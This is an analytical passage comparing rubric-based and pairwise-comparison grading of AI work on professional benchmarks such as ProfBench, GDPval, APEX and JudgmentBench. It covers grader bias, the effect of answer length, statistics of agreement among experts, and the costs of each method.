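A grader that inflates every model's score equally still ranks the models fairly. Wang, Jung and colleagues therefore measure whether a grader favors some models over others. Experts had marked responses from OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok 4. For each model, the researchers take the share of criteria that the grader marked as met and subtract the share that experts marked as met. The *bias index* is the largest of these three differences minus the smallest. All figures in the table are in percentage points.

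| Grader | o3 | R1 | Grok 4 | Bias index |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.1 | +2.8 | +2.1 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | +11.5 | +6.1 | +9.4 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | −0.5 | −5.6 | −5.0 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | −14.5 | −2.1 | −0.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, mixed reasoning | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scores all three models slightly too high, which hardly affects their order. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scores the two rival models too low and o3 about right, the pattern expected from self-preference. But GPT-4.1 nano, also from OpenAI, scores o3 far too low. The bias index measures unequal scoring whatever its cause, so a high value doesn't prove that a grader favours its own family.

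Wang, Jung and colleagues reduce the bias through their choice of grader. They score each candidate by subtracting the bias index from macro F1, then look for a high score at a low price. They chose GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with high reasoning effort for physics, chemistry and style and low effort for everything else. It scores 78.2, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because they picked this combination after seeing how each setting did on the same data, the grader might do slightly worse on new responses.

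The index also covers only three models, and it can't show how Gemini 2.5 Pro grades work by Google's own models, which matters most for APEX. A rubric doesn't always seem to prevent a grader from favouring its own work. In FrontierFinance, Krumdick and colleagues left Claude Sonnet 4.6 out of one analysis because the grader, which was the same model, appeared to favour its own spreadsheets.

### Whether a stronger grader helps

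On ProfBench, more capable models were better graders only up to a point. The combined result rose by 20.8 points from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-4.1 mini, but by only 0.5 points from GPT-4.1 mini to the full GPT-4.1.

More reasoning had a similar effect. GPT-5's combined result improved by 4.4 points from minimal to low reasoning effort, mostly because its bias index fell from 5.1 to 1.8. Its agreement with the experts rose by only about one point overall, but by much more on the few criteria about style. One such criterion requires two decimal places for every stock price and equity value, so the grader has to check each number. Raising the effort further brought no consistent gain. Wang, Jung and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning brings the marks closer to the experts' but also increases the bias towards particular models.

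Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, makes the strongest case against paying for a better grader. Six versions of two cheaper models, which differed in reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and then graded all the answers. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between the graders only 0.2%. Increasing a grader's reasoning effort changed the average score it gave by at most 0.6% of full marks. Two more expensive models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave almost the same scores as the cheaper ones.

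Lin then removed parts of the rubric for twelve of the questions. With only the criteria removed, the graders agreed as well as before. With the official answer removed too, their reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects the answers and not the choice of grader, fell from 0.89 to 0.63. Scores also rose by 7% of full marks, and reasoning effort began to matter again.

However, no person graded any of these answers. Lin shows that cheap and expensive graders are interchangeable, but they could be interchangeable and still all make the same mistakes. As a check, he included blank answer sheets and copies of the official answers, and the graders gave the blank sheets almost exactly zero and the copies almost exactly full marks. Those are the easiest cases to grade, and a legal memo usually falls somewhere between them, as memo B does.

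Exam questions with an official answer are also unusually easy to grade. The result probably carries over to criteria that state the answer, such as an annual return of 29.79% for TPG. It's less likely to apply to a spreadsheet with hidden rows, where the grader has to work out what to look at. A stronger grader seems most worth paying for in cases like that, but FrontierFinance used only one grader, so its results can't confirm this.

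### Why 89% and 66% measure different things

The 89% agreement on APEX criteria is for a narrower task than the 66% for OpenAI's automated grader on GDPval, where experts agree with each other 71% of the time. Each criterion is a small question, usually with the answer supplied, whereas a comparison also requires deciding how much each fault matters. The rubric's author has already made that decision, so the 89% doesn't measure agreement on it.

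Errors on individual criteria can also add up to a wrong verdict. Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria, of which deliverable A truly meets 14 and deliverable B meets 12. The grader has an 11% chance of getting each mark wrong, independently of the others. On average, A then scores 13.1 and B scores 11.6, so the errors shrink the gap, and each score has a standard deviation of about 1.4. The grader puts A ahead about 71% of the time, ties them 15% of the time and puts B ahead 14% of the time.

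Suppose a machine and an expert both grade this way and make independent errors. They would agree on 80% of the marks. If they used their scores to choose the better deliverable, they would agree only 67% of the time by GDPval's formula. The same two graders can therefore agree about 80% of the time on criteria and about 67% of the time on comparisons.

The grader orders two responses more reliably when the gap between them is larger. If A met 16 criteria and B only 10, the grader would put A ahead about 98% of the time. Averaging over many tasks also makes the ordering more reliable. In LexRubric, the grader and an expert disagreed on a fifth of the criteria but put 90% of the pairs of models in the same order. That figure comes from only 15 pairs, drawn from six models, two of which were practically tied on the full benchmark.

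### When the errors are related

Real errors are rarely independent, as the APEX panel showed. The next table uses the same two deliverables and the same average of 11% wrong marks, but changes where the errors fall. The second row assumes that A meets all 12 criteria that B meets, plus two more.

| Errors | A ahead | Tie | B ahead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent | 71% | 15% | 14% |
| The grader misreads a criterion, so both marks are wrong | 79% | 20% | 1% |
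| The grader passes some unmet criteria for A and B alike | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| The grader passes unmet criteria only for B | 2% | 7% | 91% |

Misreading a criterion hardly changes the order of the two deliverables, because the error usually affects both equally. General leniency hardly changes the order either, but it raises A's average score from 70% to 79% and B's from 60% to 73%. That would matter to anyone who uses the score to decide whether work is good enough to send to a client.

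In the last row, the grader gets 89% of the marks right, yet it nearly always scores the worse deliverable higher. Perhaps B's confident prose leads it to wrongly pass B on points that B only mentions. Adding more tasks wouldn't correct this if B's author always writes like that. A validation study should therefore report errors separately for each model, as Wang, Jung and colleagues do, and separately for criteria wrongly passed and wrongly failed.

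### Agreeing on the wrong criterion

All these studies test whether a grader applies a criterion as an expert would. Their agreement figures don't measure whether the criterion belonged in the rubric, so they couldn't reveal a mistake like the misleading date in the widower's criterion 21.

Luan and colleagues call their 2,600 surviving criteria "gold", by which they mean that graders apply the criteria consistently and can use them to distinguish between the products. They don't claim to have proved each criterion correct.

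Chen, Li and colleagues tried to catch bad criteria in another way. They had three Qwen models of very different sizes answer each question and looked for rubrics that gave a smaller model the higher score or barely separated the three. An AI system then proposed repairs, which legal experts had to approve, and the researchers dropped any questions that still didn't separate the models. Comparing the models' scores would expose a criterion that penalizes the right answer if the largest model gives that answer. But if all three models told the widower to serve notice by the end of 2028, criterion 21 would pass the test.

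## Which method better identifies the better work

Agreement can't show whether a grade is right, so a fair test of the two methods needs work whose quality the researcher knows from some other source. Court results are not a reliable source for legal work, because a strong brief can lose when the facts or the judge are against it. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore deliberately produced better and worse work and tested whether lawyers could identify which was better.

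### Lawyers try both methods

The 30 tasks come from BigLaw Bench, a private collection that the legal software company Harvey built to resemble work at large law firms. One task is to revise an indemnification clause in the client's favour. Claude Opus 4.6 did every task at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". Its instructions differed only in the level, which applied equally to analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance.

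Yang and colleagues recruited 51 lawyers, half of them with ten or more years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one deliverable from each level and either scored all three with Harvey's rubric or compared them in pairs, with no ties allowed. Each lawyer switched methods from one task to the next. The lawyer-written rubrics averaged 13 criteria and included penalties.

In the comparisons, lawyers picked the deliverable from the higher level 66.9% of the time. Their rubric scores were higher for that deliverable only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half.

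Pooling the lawyers' verdicts makes the gap look far larger. For each task, Yang and colleagues combined all the verdicts into one ranking of the three levels and correlated it with the intended ranking. A correct ranking scores 1, one with two neighbours swapped scores 0.5, and a reversed ranking scores −1. The average correlation was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics.

Most of that difference comes from pooling. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer is right 66.9% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54.2% of the time, the majority is right only about 64% of the time. The real results were similar. Pooled comparisons put two levels in the right order on 83% to 97% of tasks, depending on the levels, and average rubric scores did so on 53% to 60%.

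As a group, the lawyers recovered the order almost perfectly through their comparisons, as Nagl writes, but a single lawyer choosing between two memos would still have picked the lower-level one about one time in three.

Having more lawyers apply the rubrics wouldn't necessarily fix the results. Averaging their scores removes individual mistakes, but every lawyer uses the same criteria, so any fault in the criteria remains.

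### Longer work wins

A serious problem with the lawyers' success is that the higher-level work had more words in 99.3% of comparisons, so a program that only counted words would have easily outperformed the lawyers. The "excellent" deliverables were typically twice as long as the "intermediate" ones.

Yang and colleagues therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their pairs again, with the lengths reversed. For example, if the "excellent" memo had 1,500 words and the "good" one 1,000, Claude wrote a new "good" memo of about 2,000 words, and the lawyer compared it with the same "excellent" memo. The "excellent" work won 43.7% of these comparisons, down from 70.3%.

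To estimate how much of the original preference was due to length, the researchers assume that being longer helps a deliverable exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. If Q is the advantage from everything else and L the advantage from length, both in percentage points, then:

- before the reversal: 50 + Q + L = 70.3
- after the reversal: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives 13.3 points for L and 7.0 for Q. Length accounts for about two thirds of the lawyers' original advantage over guessing. If the lengths had been equal, they would have picked the "excellent" work about 57% of the time, with a margin of error from roughly 51% to 63%.

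The lawyers may have been right to prefer longer work. Extra words may contain extra analysis, and the new long versions may have been better than the short ones they replaced. The 57% can't be fairly compared with the rubrics' 54.2%, because nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed. Rubrics can reward length too, as GPT-5's verbosity settings showed on ProfBench.

The most experienced lawyers agreed least often with the intended ranking. Those with 20 or more years in practice preferred the work intended to be better in 55.7% of comparisons, against 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The more experienced group had only seven lawyers, so the difference could be due to chance, or they may have been in more of a hurry. But if they were less impressed by length, some of the "excellent" work may not have been better in any way that matters to a senior partner.

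The evidence that the three levels differed in quality is fairly weak. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience reviewed several ways of producing the differences and found this one realistic. GPT-5.4 also chose "excellent" over "good" work in 69 of 100 pairs, and "good" over "intermediate" in 67. Because that check was itself a pairwise comparison, it somewhat favors the comparison method.

### Why the rubrics did so badly

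Deliverables from different levels earned the same points on about three quarters of the positive criteria. "Excellent" deliverables earned more points than "intermediate" ones on 14.1% of criteria and fewer on 10.5%. The same strong model produced all the work with the same documents, so even the weaker versions presumably included most of what the rubric listed.

Yang and colleagues also examined the 84 criteria in five of the rubrics. They found that 80% concern one of the six qualities, mostly completeness. Few criteria would have given a memo credit for deeper analysis or better judgement.

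Nagl objects that this setup puts rubrics at a disadvantage. Real answers differ in which issues they address, and rubrics are good at detecting that. If one memo told the widower about his right to cancel the transfer and another never mentioned it, almost any rubric would score them differently. In Yang and colleagues' test, all six qualities also rose and fell together, whereas memo A is better on the law and memo B on presentation. The researchers tried some mixed profiles with GPT-5.4 as the grader, and it picked the better profile in 58% of comparisons and 45% of rubric scorings. But that trial involved no lawyers, and the intended ranking still came from the average of the six levels.

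Penalties made GPT-5.4's rubric scores worse than useless:

| Level | Points earned | Points deducted | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

Better work earned more points, but GPT-5.4 also deducted more from it, probably because the rubrics subtract points for each instance of a fault and a longer text has room for more instances. The "excellent" work therefore came last. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 ranked "excellent" work above "intermediate" work on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. The lawyers' figure rose only from 57% to 63%.

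All eight automated graders that Yang and colleagues tested favoured the higher level more often when comparing than when using the rubric. The table shows how often the lawyers and five of these graders favoured the higher level.

| Grader | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
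| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

The results do not show that Claude Opus 4.8 judges legal work better than lawyers do. A Claude model wrote all the deliverables, so another Claude model may apply the same standard of "excellent" when grading them. A grader that always chose the longer text would have scored 99.3%.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether automated graders rank the levels as the lawyers did. GPT-5.4's rankings correlated with the lawyers' at 0.375 when both used comparison and 0.200 when both used the rubric. For GPT-5.4-mini, the correlations were 0.611 and 0.242. Low rubric correlations are expected because the lawyers' own rubric rankings were close to random, and no grader can closely match random rankings.

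The smaller model's success with comparisons may not be a good sign either. The researchers could predict GPT-5.4-mini's choices from surface features such as word count, headings and sentence length with an accuracy score of 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.67 for the lawyers' choices and 0.57 for GPT-5.4's. Perhaps the smaller model's choices resemble the lawyers' partly because the same surface features influence both.

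### Law exams favour the rubric

Nagl contrasts this result with Cope's *Grading Machines*, which tested automated grading on real final exams in four subjects at leading US law schools. Nagl reports that the test covered 205 students' exams and that GPT-5's grades correlated with the professors' at 0.78 to 0.93 when it used a condensed version of the professor's rubric, and at 0.66 to 0.80 without a rubric. GPT-5 did no better when it compared exams in pairs using the rubric than when it scored them one at a time.

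So comparison had neither an advantage nor a disadvantage once the grader knew what the professor was looking for. The improvement came from the information in the rubric, which a grader can use under either method. FrontierFinance's large gain from a rubric fits this explanation, although that study didn't test comparison. Such information doesn't always help, though. Nagl notes that a grading scheme and a sample solution brought GPT-5 closer to German examiners but moved GPT-5.1 further away.

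The two legal studies conflict less than they seem to. A class of law students includes people who missed half the issues, and a rubric easily separates them from the best. Claude's three levels were much closer in quality. Each study also measured quality in a way that suited the method that did well. The professors presumably graded with the rubrics they had written, so a machine with the same rubric had a good chance of matching their grades.

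A grader using a rubric can still miss the most important mistake. Nagl describes a Polish study in which a model graded three model-written judgments from an exam for the country's public procurement appeals board. The model had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, and it gave the judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

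A good judge comparing one of the three failed judgments with a sound one would probably have chosen the sound one. But comparing the three failures only with each other would still have produced a winner, and the result would not have shown that the winner deserved to fail.

Nagl's main objection to comparison is that a preference has no fixed standard, so a student's position depends on who else took the exam. A preference also comes without reasons, and German examiners owe candidates the essential reasons for their grade. The second problem is easier to fix, since GDPval's graders explained their rankings in writing. Nagl says that he objects to how people currently run comparisons, and that nobody has tested comparisons against fixed examples with a reason for each criterion.

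Neither point shows that comparison is worse at finding the better of two memos. Nagl calls comparison the strongest challenge to rubrics on that narrower question.

### First in GDPval, twelfth in APEX

In autumn 2025, the two methods seemed to rank Claude Opus 4.1 very differently. It came first of seven models in GDPval, where experts compared its work with a professional's, but twelfth of 23 in the first edition of APEX, where a panel of models graded the work against rubrics.

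The two tests differ in so many ways besides grading method that their rankings can't show whether the attractive look of Claude's files swayed the experts but not the rubric scores.

GDPval and APEX tested different sets of models. GDPval included only six besides Claude, so at least five of the eleven that ranked above Claude in APEX were not in GDPval. A fair comparison would rank only the models tested in both.

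GDPval and APEX also test different work. GDPval covers 44 occupations and APEX covers four fields, and a model may be good at film editing notes and poor at valuations. GDPval also requires slides, spreadsheets and PDFs, whereas APEX graded text. This difference in format may explain most of the conflict by itself, because even GDPval's own experts ranked Claude behind GPT-5 on plain text. Axios reported that GPT-5 came second overall on GDPval and excelled in knowledge of the field, which is mostly what APEX's criteria measure.

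Tools and settings add more uncertainty. A model needs software to build a spreadsheet and look at the result, so GDPval partly measures how well it uses that software. Plain-text answers require much less of this skill. Reasoning effort and prompts also affect scores, and one long prompt raised GPT-5's win rate in GDPval by five points.

The graders differed, but self-preference is an unlikely explanation. One of the three models on the APEX panel was Claude Sonnet 4, so any bias toward models from the same family should have favored Claude Opus 4.1.

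Finally, even perfect graders could rank two models differently under the two methods, because a win rate ignores how large each win is. Suppose one model writes ten memos that each narrowly beat the human's, and another writes five brilliant memos and five that narrowly lose. The first has a win rate of 100% and the second 50%, but the second could still meet more rubric criteria overall because its brilliant memos might meet nearly all of theirs.

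Experts could settle much of this question by using the rubrics for GDPval's public tasks to score the Claude and GPT-5 deliverables that other experts have already compared. With the same files, tools and settings behind both rankings, any remaining difference between them would have to come from the graders or the method.

### What it means when experts disagree

GDPval's experts agreed 71% of the time, and when other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they sometimes preferred the model's work. How worrying this is depends on why they disagreed. A tired grader may give a verdict she would reverse the next morning, two careful graders may want different things from a memo, or one may have seen a mistake the other missed.

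If the disagreement is mostly noise, more graders will solve it. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) reports an extreme case of disagreement. The researchers tested four models' advice on 30 business scenarios and judged it on qualities such as how practical and well justified it was. Their 16 experts' absolute scores correlated with each other at only 0.158 on average, so one expert's scores accounted for about 2.5% of the variation in another's.

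The average of many such experts can still be useful. If r is the typical correlation between two graders, the *Spearman-Brown formula* estimates how closely the average of k graders would match the average of another k like them:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.75 for the average judgment of 16 experts when the correlation between experts is 0.158. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, and the average of all 17 professors' grades had a reliability of 0.96, which is the value the formula gives.

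Disagreement among experts also affects how to interpret an automated grader's results. If that disagreement were pure noise, even a perfect judge of business advice would correlate at only about 0.40 (the square root of 0.158) with a single expert from the management study, but at about 0.87 with the average of all 16. A company that checked an excellent grader against only one manager could therefore reject it by mistake.

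The 0.158 correlation can't be used to judge itemized rubrics, because scoring how well advice is justified is much vaguer than marking whether a memo gives a particular date. A correlation can also be low because the work was all about equally good, which leaves few differences for the experts to agree on. And the formula doesn't separate random error from differences in what experts value. If half the experts value caution and half value boldness, a large panel gives a stable average that represents neither group.

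Some disagreement does come from unclear standards. Nagl describes a study of Thai bar exam essays in which three examiners' agreement was 0.36 overall on a scale similar to kappa, but 0.75 where the grading regulations were explicit. Where the regulations gave no explicit guidance, the examiners interpreted them differently, and 22 of 26 automated graders scored in line with the majority's reading or close to it. None reproduced the minority's reading, though Nagl considers it defensible. A rubric's author would have had to choose one reading. Everyone would then have agreed, but that would not have helped settle which reading was right.

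Missed errors are the most dangerous cause, because pooling votes can make the result less accurate. Suppose each lawyer has a 40% chance of noticing memo B's wrong deadline, and everyone who misses it prefers memo B. One lawyer then picks the right memo 40% of the time, a majority vote of three lawyers picks it 35% of the time, and a majority vote of nine picks it 27% of the time. The group does worse than any of its members because of the same arithmetic that made the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study look almost perfect as a group.

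A rubric can prevent this if its author gets the deadline right, but a mistake like the one in criterion 21 affects every grader who uses the rubric. Readers who compare the work directly are more hurried than a careful rubric author, but each reader's mistakes affect only their own judgments.

Researchers could easily test whether graders disagree because of inconsistency, taste or oversight. Asking a grader to compare the same pair again a month later would show how consistent her judgments are. If two graders still disagree after reading each other's reasons, they probably differ in taste. If one realizes she missed something, the disagreement came at least partly from oversight, and the majority verdict was weak evidence of which work is better. GDPval's 71% agreement rate doesn't separate these causes.

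### From test scores to office use

The best evidence for either method would be that its grades predict outcomes outside the test, such as whether clients accept the work or have to redo it. For the widower's memo, the relevant outcome would be whether his notice is valid, which he might not find out for years.

OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), by Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar, is one attempt to connect GDPval with ordinary business use. It examines how companies used OpenAI's large reasoning models between April and November. The users were on ChatGPT's Business or Enterprise plans, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). Weekly requests to these models rose 3.5-fold per active user, while requests to all models rose 1.4-fold.

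Mokski and Sarkar then compared 19 kinds of department, such as engineering and sales. The share of requests going to the large models tended to grow faster in departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval. The correlation was 0.34, so GDPval gains account for about 12% of the differences in growth between departments. With only 19 departments, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.69, so there may be no relationship.

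The relationship may also be stronger than the figure suggests. GDPval has only five public tasks for each occupation, so gains for a single department are probably very noisy, and that noise would weaken the measured correlation.

Even a firm correlation wouldn't show that people used the models because the models' work had improved. Engineers try new models early, and AI developers work especially hard on the skills engineers need, so gains and usage could both be higher in technical departments for separate reasons. A department might also send more requests because its first attempts failed. Mokski and Sarkar acknowledge that benchmarks don't capture everything that influences usage.

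OpenAI made the benchmark and the models, owns the usage records and has a commercial interest in showing that GDPval matters. That doesn't make the result wrong, and a company trying to exaggerate could have looked for a more impressive figure than 0.34. But outsiders can't rerun the analysis or test whether another measure of usage would change the result. The study also covers only OpenAI's models, so it doesn't show whether GDPval correctly ranks different companies' models against each other.

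People can also use a model a lot without liking its work. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of a newer OpenAI model by the blogger thezvi, reports mostly negative feedback from users despite strong benchmark scores. He thinks the model is very good at producing what an automated grader will score highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, and people who complain online may not be typical users.

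The usage study's main limitation for choosing between the methods is that it has no rubric scores. If Mokski and Sarkar had also scored the same GDPval deliverables with the tasks' rubrics, they could have checked which grade followed usage more closely. Comparison's correlation of 0.34 might look good or bad next to the rubric's. An even better study would record how much editing each deliverable needed before it went to the client and check both grades against that.

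## What each method costs

A benchmark maker pays some costs once and others for each model tested. Both methods require tasks and, usually, a professional's solution to each one.

If T is the cost of the tasks and reference deliverables, R the cost of writing rubrics, c the cost of expert comparison for one model, g the cost of automated marking for one model and N the number of models, the totals are:

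- expert comparison: T + N × c
- rubric with an automated grader: T + R + N × g

The rubric is cheaper once N is greater than R / (c − g).

### Paying experts to compare

Patwardhan and colleagues don't publish what they paid GDPval's graders, so any price here is only illustrative. The public tasks average $398.46 in value and 9.49 hours of work, or about $42 an hour. At that rate, if each of the 1,980 comparisons for one model took an hour, grading would cost about $83,000.

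The real cost may well be higher. Graders took an average of 109 minutes the first time they graded a given task, which Patwardhan and colleagues value at $86 in their analysis of time savings. At that price, grading a model would cost about $170,000.

Both estimates use median US wages, which the researchers say probably understate the cost of hiring such experienced people. Mercor, the publisher of APEX, advertised average pay of $81 an hour in 2025 and more than $200 for some senior experts. At $81 an hour, a 109-minute comparison costs $147 and a full grading costs $291,000.

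GDPval's graders could rank several deliverables together. A grader who has already read the request and the source files can judge another model's work faster, so later comparisons probably take less than 109 minutes.

Expert comparison is also slow. At 109 minutes each, 1,980 comparisons take about 3,600 hours. With three graders for each of the 44 occupations, each grader would need about 27 hours per model.

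### Paying experts to write rubrics

Mercor says it spent more than $500,000 on the 200 tasks in the first edition of APEX, or more than $2,500 per task. At Mercor's advertised average rate, $2,500 would buy about 31 hours of work.

Investment banking tasks took even longer to create. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 tasks that require financial models, slide decks and reports, often several files at once. Creating them took 172 bankers more than 5,700 hours, or about 57 hours per task, although a banker can do the average task in five hours. At least four bankers worked on each task, and many drafts never made it into the benchmark.

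The rubrics average 150 criteria because different bankers noticed very different flaws in the same deliverables. At first, committees of bankers struggled to agree, and their rubrics were inconsistent between similar tasks. Lau and colleagues eventually gave the bankers criteria drafted by a language model and templates that needed only a key figure filled in.

Google DeepMind's benchmark of visually demanding office work needed far less time. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) reports that an expert spent three to eight hours per task collecting the files, solving the task and writing the rubric, which averages 71 criteria. A second expert's review took additional time.

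The published figures cover different things:

| Benchmark | What the figure covers | One-off cost per task |
|---|---|---:|
| APEX, first edition | task and rubric | over $2,500 |
| BankerToolBench | all the bankers' work, including reviews | about 57 hours |
| ProfBench | request, rubric and marks for three responses | 10 to 20 hours |
| MKA | files, reference deliverable and rubric | 3 to 8 hours |
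| LexRubric | reference answer and rubric | about $177 |

Having language models draft the rubrics saves some of this time. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, two models wrote the drafts, but people still spent about 150 hours reviewing and refining them.

Leaving experts out altogether is much cheaper. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of $1.16 per machine-written rubric, or about a quarter of that with *caching*, a discount for text a model has recently processed. At $1.16 each, rubrics for 200 tasks would cost $232. But these rubrics are for programming tasks, where a model can find much of what it needs in the existing code.

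### Applying a rubric

Once a rubric exists, a machine can apply it cheaply. Wang, Jung and colleagues priced various graders on the public half of ProfBench, which has roughly 3,700 marks. GPT-OSS-120B on low reasoning effort cost $0.50, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $41.46, or about one cent per mark. These are upper limits, since caching can cut some graders' costs by as much as 90%.

Wang, Jung and colleagues also say that the benchmark can be run for $12 "using o3 model". They may mean that o3 is the model being tested. In that case, most of the $12 probably pays for o3's answers, because their grader is so cheap.

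The extended edition of APEX also uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as its grader. *Expanding the AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (Foody, Nitski and Vidgen, 2025) reports 400 tasks and eight attempts at each. With about 15 criteria per task, grading one model takes about 48,000 marks, which would cost about $540 at ProfBench's price. The lowest estimate for a full expert comparison is more than 150 times as much.

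Experts can also apply rubrics. For LexRubric, Chen, Li and colleagues paid three experts about $1.50 each per legal question to do so, or $221 in total for 50 questions. Writing a reference answer and a rubric cost $44.10 to $73.50 per expert per question, at least 29 times as much.

The $1.50 price is surprisingly low. If it covered all six models' answers on about 19 criteria, it works out to about 1.3 cents for each of 114 marks, hardly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro costs. Either the experts worked extremely fast or the price covers less than it seems to. It would be a poor guide to what a banker would charge to check a workbook for hidden rows.

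### Long deliverables

These prices are for grading text. Prices for grading large sets of files are still hard to find in 2026. Singh and colleagues report that making the deliverable costs $5.63 to $35.28 per task, depending on the model, but that figure excludes grading. Artificial Analysis also leaves the judge out of its cost figures for GDP.pdf, a test of work with professional PDF documents.

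The cost depends heavily on how often the grader reads the same file. *RRSI* (2026) describes the grading of Harvey LAB, another of Harvey's benchmarks, with 160 tasks and 20 to 100 criteria per task. The grader judges each criterion in a separate call and rereads the deliverable each time, so a full evaluation takes roughly 14,000 readings.

If each deliverable had 20,000 *tokens*, the word fragments AI companies charge for, the grader would read 280 million tokens. At $3 per million, the price in the study of programming rubrics, this would cost $840. Caching would reduce the cost to about $95, and checking all the criteria in one reading would reduce it to about $10. The grader's reasoning would cost extra in each case.

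One reading can be enough to check all of a task's criteria. MKA's grader does this in a single session, and its marks agreed with experts' 96.2% of the time. It also runs code and looks at rendered pages, so it costs more than reading alone. Even if grading a deliverable cost as much as producing one with the cheapest model, grading all 200 would cost about $1,100.

Making the deliverables may well cost more than grading them. Singh and colleagues ran each model once per task. With Claude Fable 5.2, the most expensive model they tested, one attempt at each of the 200 tasks costs about $7,000. Eight attempts at each, as in APEX, would cost about $56,000.

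### When a rubric pays for itself

The next table shows how many models a benchmark maker could grade by expert comparison for $500,000, the amount Mercor spent on APEX. It excludes the cost of automated marking, which is too small to matter here.

| Assumed cost of a comparison | Nine comparisons per task: cost per model | Models for $500,000 | One comparison per task: cost per model | Models for $500,000 |
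|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One hour at $42 an hour | $83,000 | 6 | $9,200 | 54 |
| 109 minutes, valued at $86 | $170,000 | 3 | $19,000 | 26 |
| 109 minutes at $81 an hour | $291,000 | 1.7 | $32,000 | 15 |

The last row is probably the fairest, because Mercor's $500,000 reflects what it actually pays experts, not median wages.

Rubrics break even after fewer models than each row shows, because the $500,000 also paid for the tasks, which a comparison needs too. If the rubrics accounted for half the money, they would break even after half as many models. At $42 an hour, that would be three models with nine comparisons per task, or 27 models with one.

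APEX's tasks are shorter than GDPval's, though, so rubrics for GDPval might cost more. Comparing hours instead of dollars avoids depending on wages. At BankerToolBench's 57 hours per task, 220 tasks would take about 12,500 hours, as much as grading three or four models with nine 109-minute comparisons per task. At MKA's eight hours per task, they would take 1,760 hours, about half the time needed to grade one model that way.

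Using one comparison per task instead of nine cuts the cost by almost 90%, but it raises the margin of error to about 6.6 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish models of similar quality.

All these break-even figures are for human comparison versus automated marking. Automated comparison, which Artificial Analysis uses for GDPval-AA, avoids the cost of both experts' time and rubric writing. Cost is therefore no reason to choose a rubric over automated comparison, but the extra money pays for the expert's answers that the rubric contains.

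Comparing models with each other can also require many more verdicts. With 20 models and 220 tasks, comparing each model's deliverable once with a human's takes 4,400 verdicts, while comparing every pair of models takes 41,800.

### Costs that come back

Some supposedly one-off costs recur. Foody and colleagues expanded APEX from 200 to 400 secret tasks within months of its launch. If the new tasks cost as much as the old ones, the expansion cost another $500,000.

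Faulty rubrics can raise the cost of rubric grading. Chen, Li and colleagues paid for 872 legal questions but kept only 649, even after repairs, so the cost rose from $177 per question bought to $237 per question kept.

Fixing a single criterion costs much less if the benchmark maker has saved the deliverables. To correct criterion 21, a lawyer would change one date, and a machine could then re-mark every saved memo on that criterion alone. If expert graders had missed memo B's wrong deadline in a comparison, correcting the result would mean paying for new verdicts.

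A benchmark maker has to replace a leaked task, because a model that has seen it in training may score well without being able to do similar work. Singh and colleagues keep all 200 MKA tasks private and publish ten others as examples. Wang, Jung and colleagues keep half of ProfBench private. Keeping tasks private makes replacing them less urgent, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the rubrics.

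Tasks can also become too easy. On MKA, four older models routinely passed 6,396 of the 14,284 criteria, or 45%. The newest models pass more than 95% of those criteria, so they can show whether a model has become worse at basic work but hardly help rank the best models. Experts would have to write harder criteria to replace them.

In blinded comparison, the equivalent cost is renewing the human deliverables. Professionals would need about 2,100 hours, worth about $88,000 at median wages, to produce new solutions to GDPval's 220 public tasks. Earlier models would then have to be compared again, because their win rates refer to the old deliverables. Comparing ten of them with the new deliverables would cost between $830,000 and $2.9 million at the prices in the table. A benchmark maker could instead compare only two or three of them again and use the results to link the old and new scales,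 with some loss of accuracy.

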